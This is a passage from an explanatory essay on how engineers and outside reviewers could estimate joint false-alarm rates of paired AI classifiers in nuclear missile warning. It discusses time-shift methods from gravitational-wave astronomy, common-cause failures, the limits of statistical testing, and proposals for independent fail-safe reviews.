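Fault injection shows what happens after a given fault, but not how often that fault will occur. It also covers only the faults that engineers think of and can reproduce. NORAD reproduced the chip fault of June 1980, but its commander said that the "precise mode of failure" of November 1979 could not be replicated, according to the National Security Archive.

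### Shifting the records in time

Engineers could measure how often two classifiers agree by chance using the neutrino physicists' method of shifting one detector's record in time against the other's. A real signal no longer lines up after the shift, so any remaining matches are coincidences. The method is standard in gravitational-wave astronomy.

LIGO has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, and a gravitational wave reaches both within ten milliseconds. In *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, Abbott and colleagues (2016) shifted one detector's record against the other's about ten million times. From 16 days of joint data, they obtained the equivalent of 608,000 years of chance coincidences, none as strong as the signal they had detected. After correcting for having searched for three classes of signal, they put the rate of equally strong chance coincidences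 at less than one in 203,000 years.

Engineers could do the same with a year of alarms from an infrared classifier and a radar classifier. Shifting one record by an hour at a time gives nearly 8,760 artificial years. If each classifier raises 100 false alarms a year, a ten-minute window should produce about 3,300 chance matches across them, enough to test the coincidence formula, which ignores bursts of alarms. But if each raises only two a year, every artificial year reuses the same two alarms from each classifier, and the shifts add very little information.

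Time shifts cannot reveal common causes, because shifting the records separates the alarms that a common cause produced together. If a reflection sets off both classifiers at noon, moving one record by an hour puts their alarms an hour apart, so they no longer match. The 608,000 years of shifted data therefore show only how often alarms coincide by chance. LIGO still had only 16 days of data for measuring how often a disturbance affects both detectors at once.

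Common causes show up only in the unshifted record, as extra matches. Engineers can make such matches easier to find by lowering the thresholds during a test. Suppose each classifier then raises 100 false alarms a year and shares 5 per cent of them with its partner. The unshifted record would contain about five matches in a year, while the shifted records would average 0.4. At the normal thresholds, engineers would need about 59 false alarms from one classifier, with none shared, to rule out a 5 per cent share. Collecting that many would take about 160 years.

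Shifts of exactly one day leave the sun in almost the same position. If they produce more matches than shifts of, say, seven hours, the same lighting is probably causing false alarms in both classifiers.

The share of joint false alarms at low thresholds may differ from the share at normal ones. Weak alarms may come mostly from electronic noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, while the strongest may come from harmless rockets that both sensors detect correctly. Butler and Finelli warn against this kind of extrapolation from a range that engineers can test to one that they cannot. A small share at low thresholds therefore does not prove that a pair is safe, although a large share is still a good reason to reject it.

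### What an outside review could check

Isabelle Williams called for fail-safe reviews in all countries with nuclear weapons in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (September 2026). These are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Williams thinks AI may invalidate all three assumptions. She also wants reviews to examine more than whether a human remains in control, because AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting and so can influence how leaders interpret a warning.

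The doubt about testing is justified for joint false alarms, though not only because of AI. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, reached their conclusions about ordinary software in 1993. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

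Reviewers without access to secret data could ask the government for the reasoning behind its claimed joint false-alarm rate. If the claim is one false alarm in a thousand years and the evidence is ten quiet years plus an assumption of independence, they can reject the claim without knowing anything about the sensors. They could also ask whether engineers set the thresholds before the tests, who labelled the replayed events, whether those events were absent from both sets of training data, and whether anyone has tested the comparison component with faulty inputs.

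A contractor's good reputation is a poor substitute for such answers. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding. After five successes, the chance of failure is still one in seven.

Reviewers could run a limited test of their own. Research launches, large fires and the position of the sun are public knowledge, so reviewers could list several hundred harmless events and give the list to the government in a sealed file. Government engineers would find the matching sensor recordings, run both classifiers and report only how many events both misclassified as attacks. An adversary could learn little about the thresholds from that number alone. A list of those events would be much more dangerous and should stay secret,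 since an adversary could use it to learn how to fake an attack. Reviewers would have to trust the engineers to report honestly, or ask a few people with security clearances to watch.

Both publication and access have precedents. NORAD's conference counts were public until the mid-1980s. After the false alarms of June 1980, Senator Hart visited the command centres at the Pentagon and NORAD. Staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee also went to Strategic Air Command's headquarters and questioned defence officials. Hruby and Miller recommend publishing research on fail-safe procedures for AI unless doing so would endanger national security.

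Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when engineers cannot show that a new system meets a very strict requirement, a government can set a less strict one for the early years and treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. For missile warning, that could mean running two classifiers for several years without letting their agreement trigger anything. The trial would cover the early period, when new warning systems have tended to raise the most false alarms, but it would not prove a rate of one in a thousand years.
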